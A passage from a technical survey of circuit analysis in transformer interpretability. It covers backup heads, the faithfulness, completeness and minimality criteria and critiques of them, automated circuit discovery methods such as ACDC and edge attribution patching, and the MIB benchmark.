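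Backup heads would then not need to detect damage. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) tested this in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* by gradually weakening the signal from two name movers. If a backup head switched on when the signal was lost, its contribution should stay flat and then jump. For seven of the ten later heads they could test, the contribution instead rose roughly linearly as the signal weakened. They conclude that the opposition between these heads and the name movers is always present, and that a knockout only releases it.

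The strength of this opposition correlated at 0.82 with how well the name movers' output weights aligned with a head's query weights. Alignment with the key or value weights showed no such correlation. This fits the explanation by McDougall and colleagues, but the correlation comes from ten heads in one model.

Backup heads complicate the word "responsible" in the definition, because they are in the circuit for what they do when other heads are missing. Gong and colleagues prove that measurements of single heads in the intact model can fail to distinguish a completely dormant backup head from an irrelevant one. If Ahmad and colleagues are right, most backup heads aren't completely dormant, but their importance still becomes obvious only after an intervention.

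### What the weights add

Wang and colleagues used weights mainly to compute the copy score. They list several other checks that they did not have time to run. For duplicate token heads, they would have tested whether the QK matrix gives identical tokens a high score and whether the OV matrix copies information about position. For induction heads, they would have repeated Elhage and colleagues' analysis of copying and key composition.

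In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) later looked for some of the circuit's connections in the weights. They first tried Elhage and colleagues' composition score, but in GPT-2 small, pairs of heads with a known connection didn't reliably score higher than random pairs.

The results were much clearer when they used singular value decomposition to split each head's matrix into 64 components. One component of the S-inhibition head L8H6 had a composition score with the name mover L9H9 five standard deviations above the average for that head's components. Two components connected the duplicate token head L3H0 to the S-inhibition heads. They also tested key composition on the link from previous token heads to induction heads, but did not find a similarly simple channel.

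Merullo and colleagues then edited the weights of the S-inhibition heads. Deleting a head's highest-scoring component reduced L9H9's preference for attending to "Mary" over "John" by 7% to 14%, except in L7H3, where it had no strong effect. By following such components, they could find almost the whole circuit without running the model.

This is good evidence that the edges found by path patching correspond to something in the weights. It is weaker evidence that someone could have discovered the circuit by reading the weights, since the researchers already knew which heads to examine and which connections to expect.

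### Three separate choices

The curve circuit and the indirect-object circuit differ in where their edges come from, which inputs they cover and what their nodes are. Other circuits combine these choices differently:

| Circuit | Source of the edges | Scope | Nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curve detectors in InceptionV1 | Weights | All images | Features (single neurons) |
| Induction in a two-layer model | Weights | All text | Components (heads) |
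| Indirect-object identification | Interventions | One task | Components (heads at certain positions) |
| Attribution graph for "Aunt Sally" | Weights, scaled by attention on the prompt | One prompt | Features (transcoder units) |

**Edges.** *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) covers every channel that a model's weights permit, including channels that a given task never uses. Path patching, an intervention method, finds only the channels that affect the output on the inputs chosen for the task.

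Edges can also be found without changing any activations. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) calculates how much earlier heads contribute to the queries, keys and values in the indirect-object circuit. It notes that a component can contribute a lot and still be causally unnecessary, so the results may not agree with path patching.

*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) combines weights and activations. Its nodes are pieces of weight matrices, each of which reads one direction and writes another. An edge's score is the product of two numbers. The first measures how well the direction that one piece writes matches the direction that the next one reads. The second measures how strongly the two pieces are active together, on average, over a set of texts. A match of 0.8 and an average joint activity of 5 give a score of 4. If the pieces are never active together, the score is 0, however well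 they match. The paper also applies this method to the indirect-object circuit.

How widely a circuit applies depends on whether its edges come from weights or from interventions. Weights are the same for every input, but an intervention is run on particular inputs, so its result applies to the inputs the researchers tried. They can cover every input only if there are few enough to try them all, as in the modular addition model, which has 12,769.

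A small change can take a sentence outside the scope of the indirect-object circuit. Wang and colleagues reasoned that repeating both names should cause errors in a model that relies on detecting duplicates. After the clause that introduces the two names, they inserted a short sentence about the indirect object, such as "Mary had a good day". The model then ranked "John" above "Mary" 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence mentioned John a third time instead, the rate was only 0.4%, so the increase was not caused simply by adding a sentence.

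The circuit therefore helped the researchers predict a failure on sentences they had not used to find it. But they don't fully understand what happens in these sentences. For example, the S-inhibition heads also attend to the second "Mary", which the original analysis doesn't cover.

Researchers can read a circuit's edges from weights without using features as nodes, as they did for the induction circuit. The attribution graph uses features as nodes but covers only one prompt. A task can also select parts much smaller than an attention head. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) scores individual entries of the weight matrices by their importance for a task. Its edges are weights, but the prompts determine which weights belong to the circuit.

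Researchers can also use the methods in one column of the table to test a circuit from another. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues did this for induction in their own two-layer attention-only model, using 100,000 passages of web text. They first tested the simplest version of Elhage and colleagues' account, in which the induction heads get their queries and values directly from the tokens and get their keys through a previous token head. On their scale, 0% means a hypothesis does no better than ignoring the induction heads, and 100% means it reproduces the model's loss on every token.

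The simple account scored 28.2%. Many first-layer heads attend partly to their own position, so they can also pass on information about the current token. When the researchers included these paths and limited the key paths to the previous token, the score rose to 48.6%. The simple account describes a real mechanism but leaves out paths that the induction heads in this model also depend on heavily.

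## Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Path patching tests one connection at a time, so it can't show whether the 26 heads together account for the behaviour. Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for judging the circuit as a whole. All three use F(C), the average logit difference over the task sentences when every head outside circuit C is knocked out. F(M), the same average for the full model, is 3.56. C∖K is the circuit with a set of nodes, K, also knocked out, and K∪{v} is K plus one more node, v.

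- **Faithfulness:** the circuit performs like the model, so |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
- **Completeness:** the circuit and the model still agree after losing the same nodes, so |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| is small for every subset K of C.
- **Minimality:** every node does necessary work. For each node v in C, there is some set K of other nodes in C for which |F(C∖(K∪{v})) − F(C∖K)| is large.

### A model with two identical routes

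Wang and colleagues explain the criteria with a model that has two identical routes to the answer, joined by OR. Suppose route A runs through nodes a₁ and a₂, and route B runs through b₁ and b₂. The logit difference is 4 if at least one route is intact and 0 if both are broken. The model also contains a node u that does nothing.

| Proposed circuit | Nodes removed from circuit and model | Circuit's score | Model's score |
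|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | None | 4 | 4 |
| Route A | a₁ | 0 | 4 |
| Both routes | None | 4 | 4 |
| Both routes | a₁ | 4 | 4 |
| Both routes | a₁ and b₁ | 0 | 0 |

Route A alone is perfectly faithful but incomplete. Someone who knew only this route would wrongly expect the model to fail without a₁. A circuit with both routes is faithful and complete.

The circuit with both routes is also minimal, even though removing a₁ alone doesn't change its score. With K = {b₁, b₂} removed, the circuit still scores 4, but removing a₁ as well lowers the score to 0. The minimality score of a₁ is therefore 4, and the same argument applies to the other three nodes. A circuit that also included u would not be minimal, because removing u doesn't change the score for any choice of K. Without the minimality criterion, the whole model would count as a perfect circuit.

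### The scores of the indirect-object circuit

The indirect-object circuit recovers 87% of GPT-2 small's logit difference, falling 0.46 short of the model's 3.56.

Completeness is harder to establish because it must hold for every K, and 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues chose K in three ways:

- They picked ten sets at random, and the gaps between circuit and model were small.
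- They removed one whole class of heads at a time, such as all the name movers. The gaps were again small.
- They built ten sets greedily, choosing nodes one by one to make the gap as large as possible. The largest gap was 3.09, which is 87% of the model's original logit difference. (It is a coincidence that the circuit's faithfulness is also 87%.)

The circuit looks complete by the first two methods, but the third shows that it isn't. A gap of 3.09 is nearly as large as the gap between the intact model and a model with no preference for either name. The greedy sets mostly mix heads from several classes and have no obvious interpretation, so they don't show what the circuit is missing.

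Minimality needs only one suitable K for each node. For most heads, Wang and colleagues used the other heads in the same class as K, but for some they had to choose K more carefully. Every node then changed the score by at least 1% of the model's logit difference, or about 0.04. This is evidence that the circuit contains no completely irrelevant heads, but the test is easy to pass because the researchers could look for a K that made each node matter.

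"Interpretability in the Wild" also tests a naive circuit of 13 heads, which leaves out the backup name movers, the negative name movers and the three heads with less focused attention. Its logit difference is only 0.1 away from the model's, so by this measure it is more faithful than the full circuit. One likely reason is that it lacks the negative name movers, which lower the logit difference. But the model does much better than the naive circuit after the same random or class-wise knockouts, which shows that the naive circuit is incomplete. The full circuit's 13 extra heads clearly help on these tests. There is no sign that they help on the hardest completeness test, the greedy search, which finds similarly large gaps for both circuits.

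### How the method changes the score

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, by Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, lists six choices that go into a faithfulness score, including what replaces the missing activations and at which token positions. It compares seven earlier studies and finds that no two made all the same choices.

They then varied the choices for the indirect-object circuit:

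- Replacing activations only on the connections outside the circuit, instead of replacing the outputs of whole heads, raised the score substantially.
- Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation.
- Ignoring token positions, so that a head in the circuit counts as part of it everywhere in the sentence, changed the score too. Scores were consistently lower when the researchers ablated at every position.
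- Computing the means over more three-name sentences raised the score.
- The circuit scored higher on sentences that name the subject first ("John and Mary … John gave") than on sentences that name the indirect object first.

The version that cuts connections at specific token positions fits Wang and colleagues' hypothesis best, because they describe their circuit in terms of connections and positions. The median score under this version was well over 100%.

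Even the order of the arithmetic matters. Suppose the task has two sentences:

| | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence 1 | 6 | 4.5 | 75% |
| Sentence 2 | 1 | 2 | 200% |
| Average | 3.5 | 3.25 | 138% |

Dividing the circuit's average difference by the model's gives 3.25/3.5 = 93%, while averaging the two shares gives 138%. Wang and colleagues used the first method, and Miller and colleagues got much higher scores with the second. A reader can't tell from either number that the circuit is too weak on one sentence and too strong on the other.

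The real circuit has this problem. Its scores vary widely between sentences, and a few are in the tens of thousands of per cent. Scores can be this extreme when the model's own difference is close to zero. For example, if the model's difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 1, the score is 10,000%. Miller and colleagues argue that a good circuit should have a low variance across sentences as well as a good average, because errors that cancel out can also produce a good average.

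They don't think there is one correct kind of ablation. Zero ablation suits a circuit meant to include whatever makes the model output a name at all, and mean ablation suits one meant to cover only the choice between the names. On this view, a score of 87% is incomplete without the ablation method, because the method helps define the task.

### Failures on ordinary sentences

uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, looked for the inputs on which a circuit does worst. They tested the indirect-object circuit, the circuit for "greater-than" prompts about years, and a circuit that predicts which function parameter comes next in the documentation of Python code (the "docstring" task). For each task they paired 1,000 clean inputs with 1,000 corrupted ones, ran the circuit on all million pairs with resample ablation, and measured the KL divergence between its predictions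 and the model's.

| Circuit | Average divergence | Largest divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 5.15 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 12.07 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 5.31 |

The indirect-object circuit did worst on "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to". The model predicted "Tiffany", but with replacement activations from a sentence about Samuel, Adam and Daniel, the circuit's top three predictions were "them", "the" and "Daniel". Many of the other bad cases involved a kiss or a necklace, so uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that some components outside the circuit become active only in romantic contexts. The dataset has only eight objects, and they expect that other objects could be just as bad.

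One reason to discount these numbers is that the corrupted sentences could mention a different place and object, which the original tests kept the same. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend the change because, in Wang and colleagues' account, the place and object play no part in finding the name. When they repeated the test with sentences matched for place and object, the average divergence for the indirect-object circuit fell from 5.15 to 0.59, but the worst case was still more than 15 standard deviations above the average.

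Second, KL divergence covers every possible next token, while Wang and colleagues only claimed to explain the difference between the logits of two names. A circuit that predicts "them" may still rank "Tiffany" above "Sean". This doesn't account for all the failures. In some of the worst-matched cases, the circuit gave high probability to the subject's name, even though it is supposed to explain how the model avoids that mistake.

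The greater-than circuit held up much better. Even in its ten worst cases, its most likely answer matched the model's. Those cases were also predictable. The clean prompt had a late year such as 1694, which allows few answers, and the corrupted prompt had an early one such as 1601, which allows nearly all of them.

Random sampling can give an upper bound on how common bad cases are. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate that with 1,049 independent samples, the 99.5th percentile of the sample has a 95% chance of being at least as high as the true 99th percentile. This bound does not cover the remaining 1% of inputs.

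### Comparing circuits with chance

A gap of 0.46 is hard to judge without knowing what a random circuit would score. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, replaced the search over subsets K with statistical tests. Three of them are strict:

- **Equivalence:** on a random input, the circuit and the model should be about equally likely to outperform each other. With the tolerance that the researchers chose, the circuit may win between 40% and 60% of the time.
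- **Independence:** when the circuit is knocked out, the remaining model's scores should be statistically independent of the full model's scores.
- **Minimality:** removing an edge should matter more than removing a useless one. To find out what a useless edge looks like, the researchers add a random path to the circuit and then remove one of the new edges. An edge of the circuit should have a larger effect than these in over 90% of comparisons.

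They applied the tests to six circuits. Two come from Tracr, a tool that compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer, so the correct circuit is known in advance.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
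| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The induction and docstring circuits come from very small transformers. The two circuits from GPT-2 small fail every test. About 20% of the edges in the indirect-object circuit and 50% of those in the greater-than circuit can be removed without making the circuit less faithful. The greater-than circuit can fail the minimality test and still do well in the worst-case test because unnecessary edges don't make a circuit's predictions worse.

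The strict tests can misjudge how similar a circuit is to its model. The equivalence test rejects a circuit that falls short by 0.01 on every sentence but passes one that is far too high on half the sentences and far too low on the other half. The minimality test also treats backups differently from Wang and colleagues' criterion. In the model with two routes, removing any single edge changes nothing, so every edge would count as unnecessary under the test. Some of the indirect-object circuit's failure could therefore be due to redundancy in GPT-2 small rather than mistakes by the researchers. Passes also need careful interpretation, because a circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests when the data fail to show a difference, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often a bad circuit would pass.

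Two less strict tests compare each circuit with random ones. The indirect-object circuit is significantly more faithful than random circuits that contain 90% of the model's edges. Knocking out the circuit also does significantly more damage than knocking out the same number of edges from the rest of the model.

With resample ablation, but not with zero ablation, knocking out the indirect-object circuit did more damage than knocking out the entire model. Shi and colleagues conclude that a circuit can't be judged by knockout damage alone.

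### Proofs, and four meanings of "minimal"

Testing a circuit on sampled inputs can miss failures on inputs that were not sampled. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove that a circuit stays close to its model over a whole continuous region of inputs, such as every image whose pixels differ from those of a given photograph by at most a small amount. They join a copy of the circuit to the full network and give both to a verifier, a program that calculates guaranteed limits on a network's outputs. They can also prove that the circuit stays close to the model for every replacement activation that a region of inputs could produce. This addresses the problem that results can depend on which reference inputs are chosen.

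They tested the method on small networks for four image tasks. When they built circuits by checking sampled images, 9.5% to 46.5% of the circuits stayed within tolerance over the whole region, depending on the task. All the certified circuits stayed within tolerance, by design, and they were only slightly larger. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the average size rose from 12.6 to 15.8 neurons, and the average time rose from 0.3 seconds to about ten minutes. Current verifiers can't handle state-of-the-art models.

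Hadad and colleagues also distinguish four kinds of minimality. In their example, a model receives two bits, x₁ and x₂, and has six nodes:

- v₁ = x₂
- v₂ = v₃ = x₁
- v₄ = v₅ = x₁ XOR x₂
- v₆ = x₂ XOR x₂, which is always 0

The output is the XOR of all six nodes, so it is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. The two copies of x₁ cancel, as do v₄ and v₅, so the output always equals x₂. A circuit is faithful here if the XOR of its nodes equals x₂ on every input.

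| Kind of minimality | Requirement for a faithful circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one particular node breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅ |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single node breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of nodes breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer nodes | v₁ |

The locally minimal circuit can still be reduced by removing v₂ and v₃ together, because their effects cancel out. Even the first circuit in the table satisfies Wang and colleagues' criterion, because removing any of its five nodes changes the output. A circuit can therefore meet that criterion without being small.

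A natural way to find a small circuit is to start with the whole model and go through its components in turn, removing each one if the circuit stays faithful without it. Hadad and colleagues prove that this yields a subset-minimal circuit if faithfulness is monotonic, meaning that adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. They also give conditions under which their certified version of faithfulness is monotonic.

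Wang and colleagues' measure is not monotonic. If we call a circuit faithful when its gap to the model is below 0.2, the naive circuit passes with a gap of 0.1. Adding the other 13 heads raises the gap to 0.46, so the larger circuit fails. With such a measure, a search that removes one component at a time can stop at a circuit much larger than necessary.

To find out how small a circuit could be, Hadad and colleagues look for "blocking sets", groups of components from which every faithful circuit must include at least one. In the model with two routes, {a₁, b₁} is a blocking set because losing both nodes breaks both routes. The others are {a₁, b₂}, {a₂, b₁} and {a₂, b₂}. The smallest circuits that include a node from each set are {a₁, a₂} and {b₁, b₂}. The smallest faithful circuit is therefore a single route, which fails the completeness test. A proof that a circuit is as small as possible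 can't replace that test, because a circuit that only has to be faithful can be made smaller by leaving out backups.

### A circuit that does better than its model

Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, apply some of these criteria to much larger models. Their prompts contain sentences with arbitrary labels, such as "The soup was cold and the waiter rude -> bar" and "A gorgeous evening with old friends -> foo". The model has to label a new sentence. In Qwen3-4B, a model with 1,152 attention heads, they describe three main groups of heads:

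- About 20 "writers" in the middle layers copy the class of each sentence, such as praise or complaint, into the residual stream at its label.
- About 90 "readers" in later layers attend from the end of the prompt to labels whose class matches the new sentence, and copy those labels.
- About 24 "brakes" push against whichever label came last, which stops the model from simply repeating it.

Other heads detect whether any label has occurred twice. Their signal makes the readers attend to the labels instead of the first token of the prompt.

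To test faithfulness, Gao and Gao keep a chosen set of heads and replace the output of every other head, but only at the last token position. The full model still processes the examples, so the test covers how the circuit reads the labels and not how the class information gets there. Their measure is the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the other label. With resample ablation, the results were:

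| Heads kept at the last position | Labels "foo" and "bar" | Labels "zorp" and "quil" |
|---|---|---|
| All (intact model) | 0.55 | 1.14 |
| 79 chosen heads | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| Random heads, about as many | −0.10 | 0.16 |
| 189 chosen heads | 1.44 | 2.40 |

Gao and Gao say the 79 heads keep about 60% of the margin. In these figures, the share is 49% for one pair of labels and 59% for the other, and somewhat higher with mean ablation. The set of 189 heads adds 110 that they found using meaningful labels, such as "animal" and "food". It scores more than 200% for both pairs.

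A score above 100% can mean that the circuit leaves out components that work against the behaviour. Gao and Gao support this explanation by showing that removing the remaining heads in the later layers raises the margin, so on balance those heads also work against the behaviour.

The 189 heads are therefore more than sufficient to do the task, but they don't reproduce the model's behaviour and would predict its confidence badly. By Wang and colleagues' formula, their gap for "foo" and "bar" is 0.89, compared with 0.28 for the 79 heads and 0.65 for the random ones. The 189 heads would rank first on task performance alone but last on how closely they match the model.

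A high score can also come from a mistake in the ablation. Gao and Gao first took the replacement activations from the next prompt in their dataset. For invented labels, the next prompt was often the same one with a different pair of labels, so the replacements still carried useful information about the answer. On the labels "foo" and "bar", the 79 heads appeared to score 0.49 higher than the intact model, but with properly matched prompts they scored 0.28 lower.

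The choice of reference can also make a circuit look useless. When Gao and Gao used average activations from ordinary text, the chosen heads did no better than random heads or no heads. They attribute this to replacing about a thousand outputs with values far from those the later layers normally receive.

Gao and Gao call the circuit complete within the layers where the mechanism operates, because no band of later layers contains leftover heads whose removal does harm. They also checked that sets of heads chosen on one group of prompts had similar effects on new prompts. To test completeness in Wang and colleagues' sense, they would instead have to remove the same heads from both the circuit and the model and compare the results.

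They didn't run Wang and colleagues' minimality test either. They report that no single reader is necessary: removing the most important one causes a drop of 0.09, while removing 20 together causes a drop of 0.74. No head directly adds more than 0.2 to the margin, so a margin of 1.3 needs contributions from at least seven heads. They argue that, for such a group, it makes more sense to describe what the heads collectively read and write than to look for a minimal list.

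### Can a weight-based circuit meet these criteria?

The three formulas require a set of inputs, a score and a way of running the circuit by itself, and the 2020 definition specifies none of these. A researcher can choose them, but the result then depends on those choices.

In the earlier example of a curve detector, input C detects curves in the opposite orientation and has a weight of −3. Suppose the score is the detector's activation, and removing an input means setting it to 0. On images of curves in the preferred orientation, C is already inactive, so removing it doesn't change the score and C fails the minimality test. On images of the opposite curve, removing C raises the detector's activation from 0 to 1, so C passes. The weight is −3 in both cases, so failing the test would show only that the connection isn't needed for those images, not that someone had misread the weight.

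Faithfulness and completeness are more serious challenges, because anyone who reads an algorithm off a few large weights is claiming that the rest can be ignored. If the detector behaved differently with only those weights, the explanation would be missing something. The tests that suit weight-based circuits best, predicting the effect of an edit and rebuilding the circuit by hand, also check this claim, but they don't produce a standard score, unlike Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' test of the induction circuit.

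The compiled circuits in Shi and colleagues' study come closest to a direct test, because the program that produced the weights determines which edges the model uses. These circuits passed all three strict tests, so a circuit known from its weights can meet criteria designed for task circuits. But the models are tiny, and their weights implement a program exactly, which can't be assumed of a trained model.

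The two kinds of circuit can differ even for a compiled model. Miller and colleagues examined a compiled model that computes the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. An attention head in this model uses its edge from the input only for token positions. Positions are the same for every input, so resample ablation replaces them with identical values and the edge appears unnecessary. Zero ablation removes the positions, so the edge appears essential. A circuit read from the weights would include the edge because the program uses it.

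## Automated circuit discovery and the choices it takes as input

Wang and colleagues found the indirect-object circuit through many rounds of path patching, and decided after each round what to test next. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, observed that several studies had followed much the same routine, and described it in three steps:

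1. Choose a behaviour, a set of prompts that produces it, and a metric for how well the model performs it.
2. Choose the granularity, which turns the model into a computational graph.
3. Patch activations repeatedly, removing as many components and connections as possible.

Researchers then vary the prompts or the granularity and repeat the steps until they are satisfied with their explanation. Conmy and colleagues automated only the third step. Their program took the results of the first two as inputs, and people still had to work out what the remaining parts do. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) notes that this last task still largely requires human analysis, and proposes a benchmark for testing AI agents on it.

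### The ACDC algorithm

The program, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), starts with the whole graph and tries to delete its edges one at a time. When it deletes an edge, the later node receives the earlier node's activation from a corrupted prompt instead of the real one. ACDC then measures the KL divergence between the full model's predictions and the reduced graph's, averaged over the prompts.

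1. Set the circuit H equal to the full graph G.
2. Sort the nodes from output to input and begin at the output.
3. Temporarily delete one edge that enters the current node, which gives H_new.
4. If KL(G, H_new) − KL(G, H) is less than a threshold τ, leave the edge out permanently. Otherwise, put it back.
5. Do the same for the node's other incoming edges, then move on to the next node.

Suppose a node has incoming edges from A, B and C, and τ is 0.05.

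| Edge tested | KL before | KL without the edge | Rise | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 | Leave out |
| B | 0.02 | 0.42 | 0.40 | Put back |
| C | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.04 | Leave out |

The node keeps only its edge from B. The final divergence of 0.06 is above the threshold because τ limits the increase from each deletion, not the total.

The order of testing can also matter. If A and B carry the same information, B looks essential only because ACDC has already removed A. Had ACDC tested B first, it would have kept A. Conmy and colleagues confirmed this with a toy transformer in which either of two heads is enough to produce the output. ACDC found only one of them. Such a circuit can be faithful, but it is incomplete in the same way as the single route in Wang and colleagues' example.

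### What ACDC found and what it missed

On the greater-than task, ACDC selected 68 of about 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small. All 68 were in the circuit that researchers had previously found by hand, and they covered all five of its component types. Conmy and colleagues' version of the hand-found circuit has 262 edges, so ACDC recovered only about a quarter of them.

On the indirect-object task, one run of ACDC took eight minutes and found nine heads, all among the 26 in Wang and colleagues' circuit. It missed the negative name movers. With a much lower threshold, ACDC kept 443 edges and found these heads, but it also included several that are not in the original circuit. When Conmy and colleagues replaced KL divergence with the logit difference, ACDC didn't find the negative heads at any threshold, because deleting a head that lowers the logit difference improves the score, so ACDC always leaves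 it out.

To compare settings, Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC at many thresholds. They plotted the share of the known circuit's edges that it recovered against the share of other edges that it wrongly included. The area under this curve is 1 if recovery is perfect.

| Replacement activations and metric | Docstring | Greater-than | Indirect object | Compiled model (proportion) | Compiled model (reversing a list) |
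|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted prompt, KL divergence | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.87 | – | – |
| Corrupted prompt, task's own metric | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.20 |
| Zero, KL divergence | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.54 | – | – |
| Zero, task's own metric | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

No row is best for every task. Zero ablation recovers both compiled circuits perfectly but does badly on the indirect-object task. The 68-edge result used the task's own metric, for which the area is only 0.46, so it depended on a well-chosen threshold. (An area below 0.5 isn't necessarily worse than guessing here, because the researchers assumed the worst possible results between the thresholds they tried.) The three circuits in ordinary language models are also an uncertain standard, since the people who found them may have included unnecessary edges and missed important ones.

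The granularity of the graph determines what ACDC can find. In the docstring task, one head does two different jobs at two token positions. Conmy and colleagues didn't give each position its own node, because that would have made the search much slower, so ACDC couldn't separate the two jobs. They did split the graph by position for prompts such as "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't", which GPT-2 small continues with "he". In the resulting circuit, two heads carry information about the name to the word "is", and later heads carry it from there to the end of the prompt. A graph without positions could have included the same heads, but it wouldn't have shown that the information passes through "is".

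### The test on reset networks

A search that tries thousands of subgraphs might find one that produces the behaviour by accident. To test for this, Conmy and colleagues made "reset networks" by shuffling numbers within a trained model's attention matrices and MLP biases. This preserves general properties such as the average size of the activations but destroys the model's algorithm, so a good method should fail to find a circuit in a reset network.

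Conmy and colleagues ran the test on induction with ACDC and two older pruning methods they had adapted. Subnetwork probing uses gradient descent to learn which components to keep, and head importance scoring ranks components by the gradient of the metric. All three methods found subgraphs that matched the original model's behaviour much better in the trained network than in the reset one. But with zero ablation, both older methods could also find subgraphs of the reset network that moved towards the original behaviour. Subnetwork probing did so to some extent with corrupted activations too. They conclude that the two older methods are somewhat more prone to finding circuits that don't exist.

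### Faster methods

ACDC is slow because it needs a separate forward pass for every edge, as *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) points out. Its successors estimate the importance of all the edges together.

**Edge attribution patching (EAP)** replaces each experiment with a linear estimate. It multiplies the change in the earlier node's output between the clean and corrupted prompts by the gradient of the metric at the later node. If the output would fall by 2 and the metric rises by 0.5 per unit of output, the estimated effect is −1. According to the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), this takes two forward passes and one backward pass for the whole graph. The researcher then keeps the *k* edges with the largest estimates in absolute value. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), which introduced EAP, warns that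 the method can't use KL divergence from the full model as its metric. Before any edge is patched, that divergence is at its minimum of 0, so its gradient is zero and every edge would score 0.

**EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG)** corrects some of the errors in EAP's linear estimate. Suppose the logit difference rises by 4 for each unit of a node's output until the output reaches 1, and then stays flat. The output is 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, so corrupting it lowers the logit difference by 4. The gradient at 2 is zero, so EAP estimates no effect. EAP-IG averages the gradient at several points between the two prompts. Over the whole range the average is 2, and multiplying it by the change of −2 gives the correct effect of −4. EAP-IG needs a few more passes through the model than EAP.

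**Learned masks** give each edge a number between 0 and 1 that mixes its clean and corrupted activations. With a mask value of 0.7, a clean activation of 5 and a corrupted one of 1 become 0.7×5 + 0.3×1 = 3.8. Gradient descent adjusts all the masks together to preserve the model's behaviour, while a penalty pushes them towards 0. Afterwards, the researcher rounds each mask to 0 or 1. This method accounts for edges in combination, but the resulting circuit depends on the strength of the penalty, much as ACDC's circuit depends on its threshold. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) removes the penalty. At each training step, its method picks a random circuit size and shifts the scores that determine the masks by an equal amount until the masks add up to that size. One training run then ranks the components for every circuit size.

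EAP and EAP-IG score each edge separately, so their scores can be misleading when backup heads compensate for corrupted ones. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) shows this with the indirect-object circuit. Corrupting the name movers as a group had an effect of 0.14, compared with 0.74 for their backups, which makes the backups look more important. When the researchers held later components at their original values so that they couldn't compensate, the effects were 1.16 and 0.60. Their method, JuntaLearner, therefore learns which sets of heads do the most damage when corrupted together. Starting with large sets and gradually shrinking them improved its results on all three models they tried. Holding later heads fixed during training was less reliable and lowered every score on GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B.

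Other researchers try to train a system once and reuse it to find circuits for new tasks. *MechRL* (2026) trains an agent to remove edges, rewarding it for circuits that stay faithful. The trained agent also found circuits for behaviours not seen in training, with no further search. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) trains a graph neural network on known circuits and applies it to new pairs of models and tasks, but doesn't claim that this method is the strongest.

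### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Since each study chose its own prompts and metrics, it was hard to tell which method was best. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, fixed these choices for four tasks and four language models: indirect objects, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. Faithfulness in the benchmark is the share of the model's logit difference that a circuit recovers, counted from a model with everything ablated. The benchmark tests circuits that contain from 0.1% to 100% of the edges and combines the results in two ways:

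- The **circuit performance ratio (CPR)** is the area under the curve of faithfulness against size. Higher is better.
- The **circuit-model distance (CMD)** is the area between that curve and 1. Lower is better.

If a method's circuits matched the model at every size, its CPR would be 1 and its CMD would be 0. If its circuits had twice the model's logit difference at almost every size, its CPR would be about 2, which looks better, but its CMD would be about 1, which is very bad.

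These are some of the original CMD results:

| Method | Indirect object, GPT-2 small | Indirect object, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Harder science questions, Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Patching every edge separately | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.56 | – |
| EAP, mean ablation | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| EAP, corrupted prompts | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
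| EAP-IG, corrupted prompts | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | – |

This version of EAP-IG did best on average. Patching every edge separately measures exactly what EAP estimates, yet it did much worse on Qwen-2.5. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons. The method is slow, so they ran it on fewer examples, and the effect of removing one edge may not predict the effect of removing many. Using corrupted prompts worked better than mean ablation, but the benchmark also tests circuits with corrupted prompts, which gives that choice an advantage.

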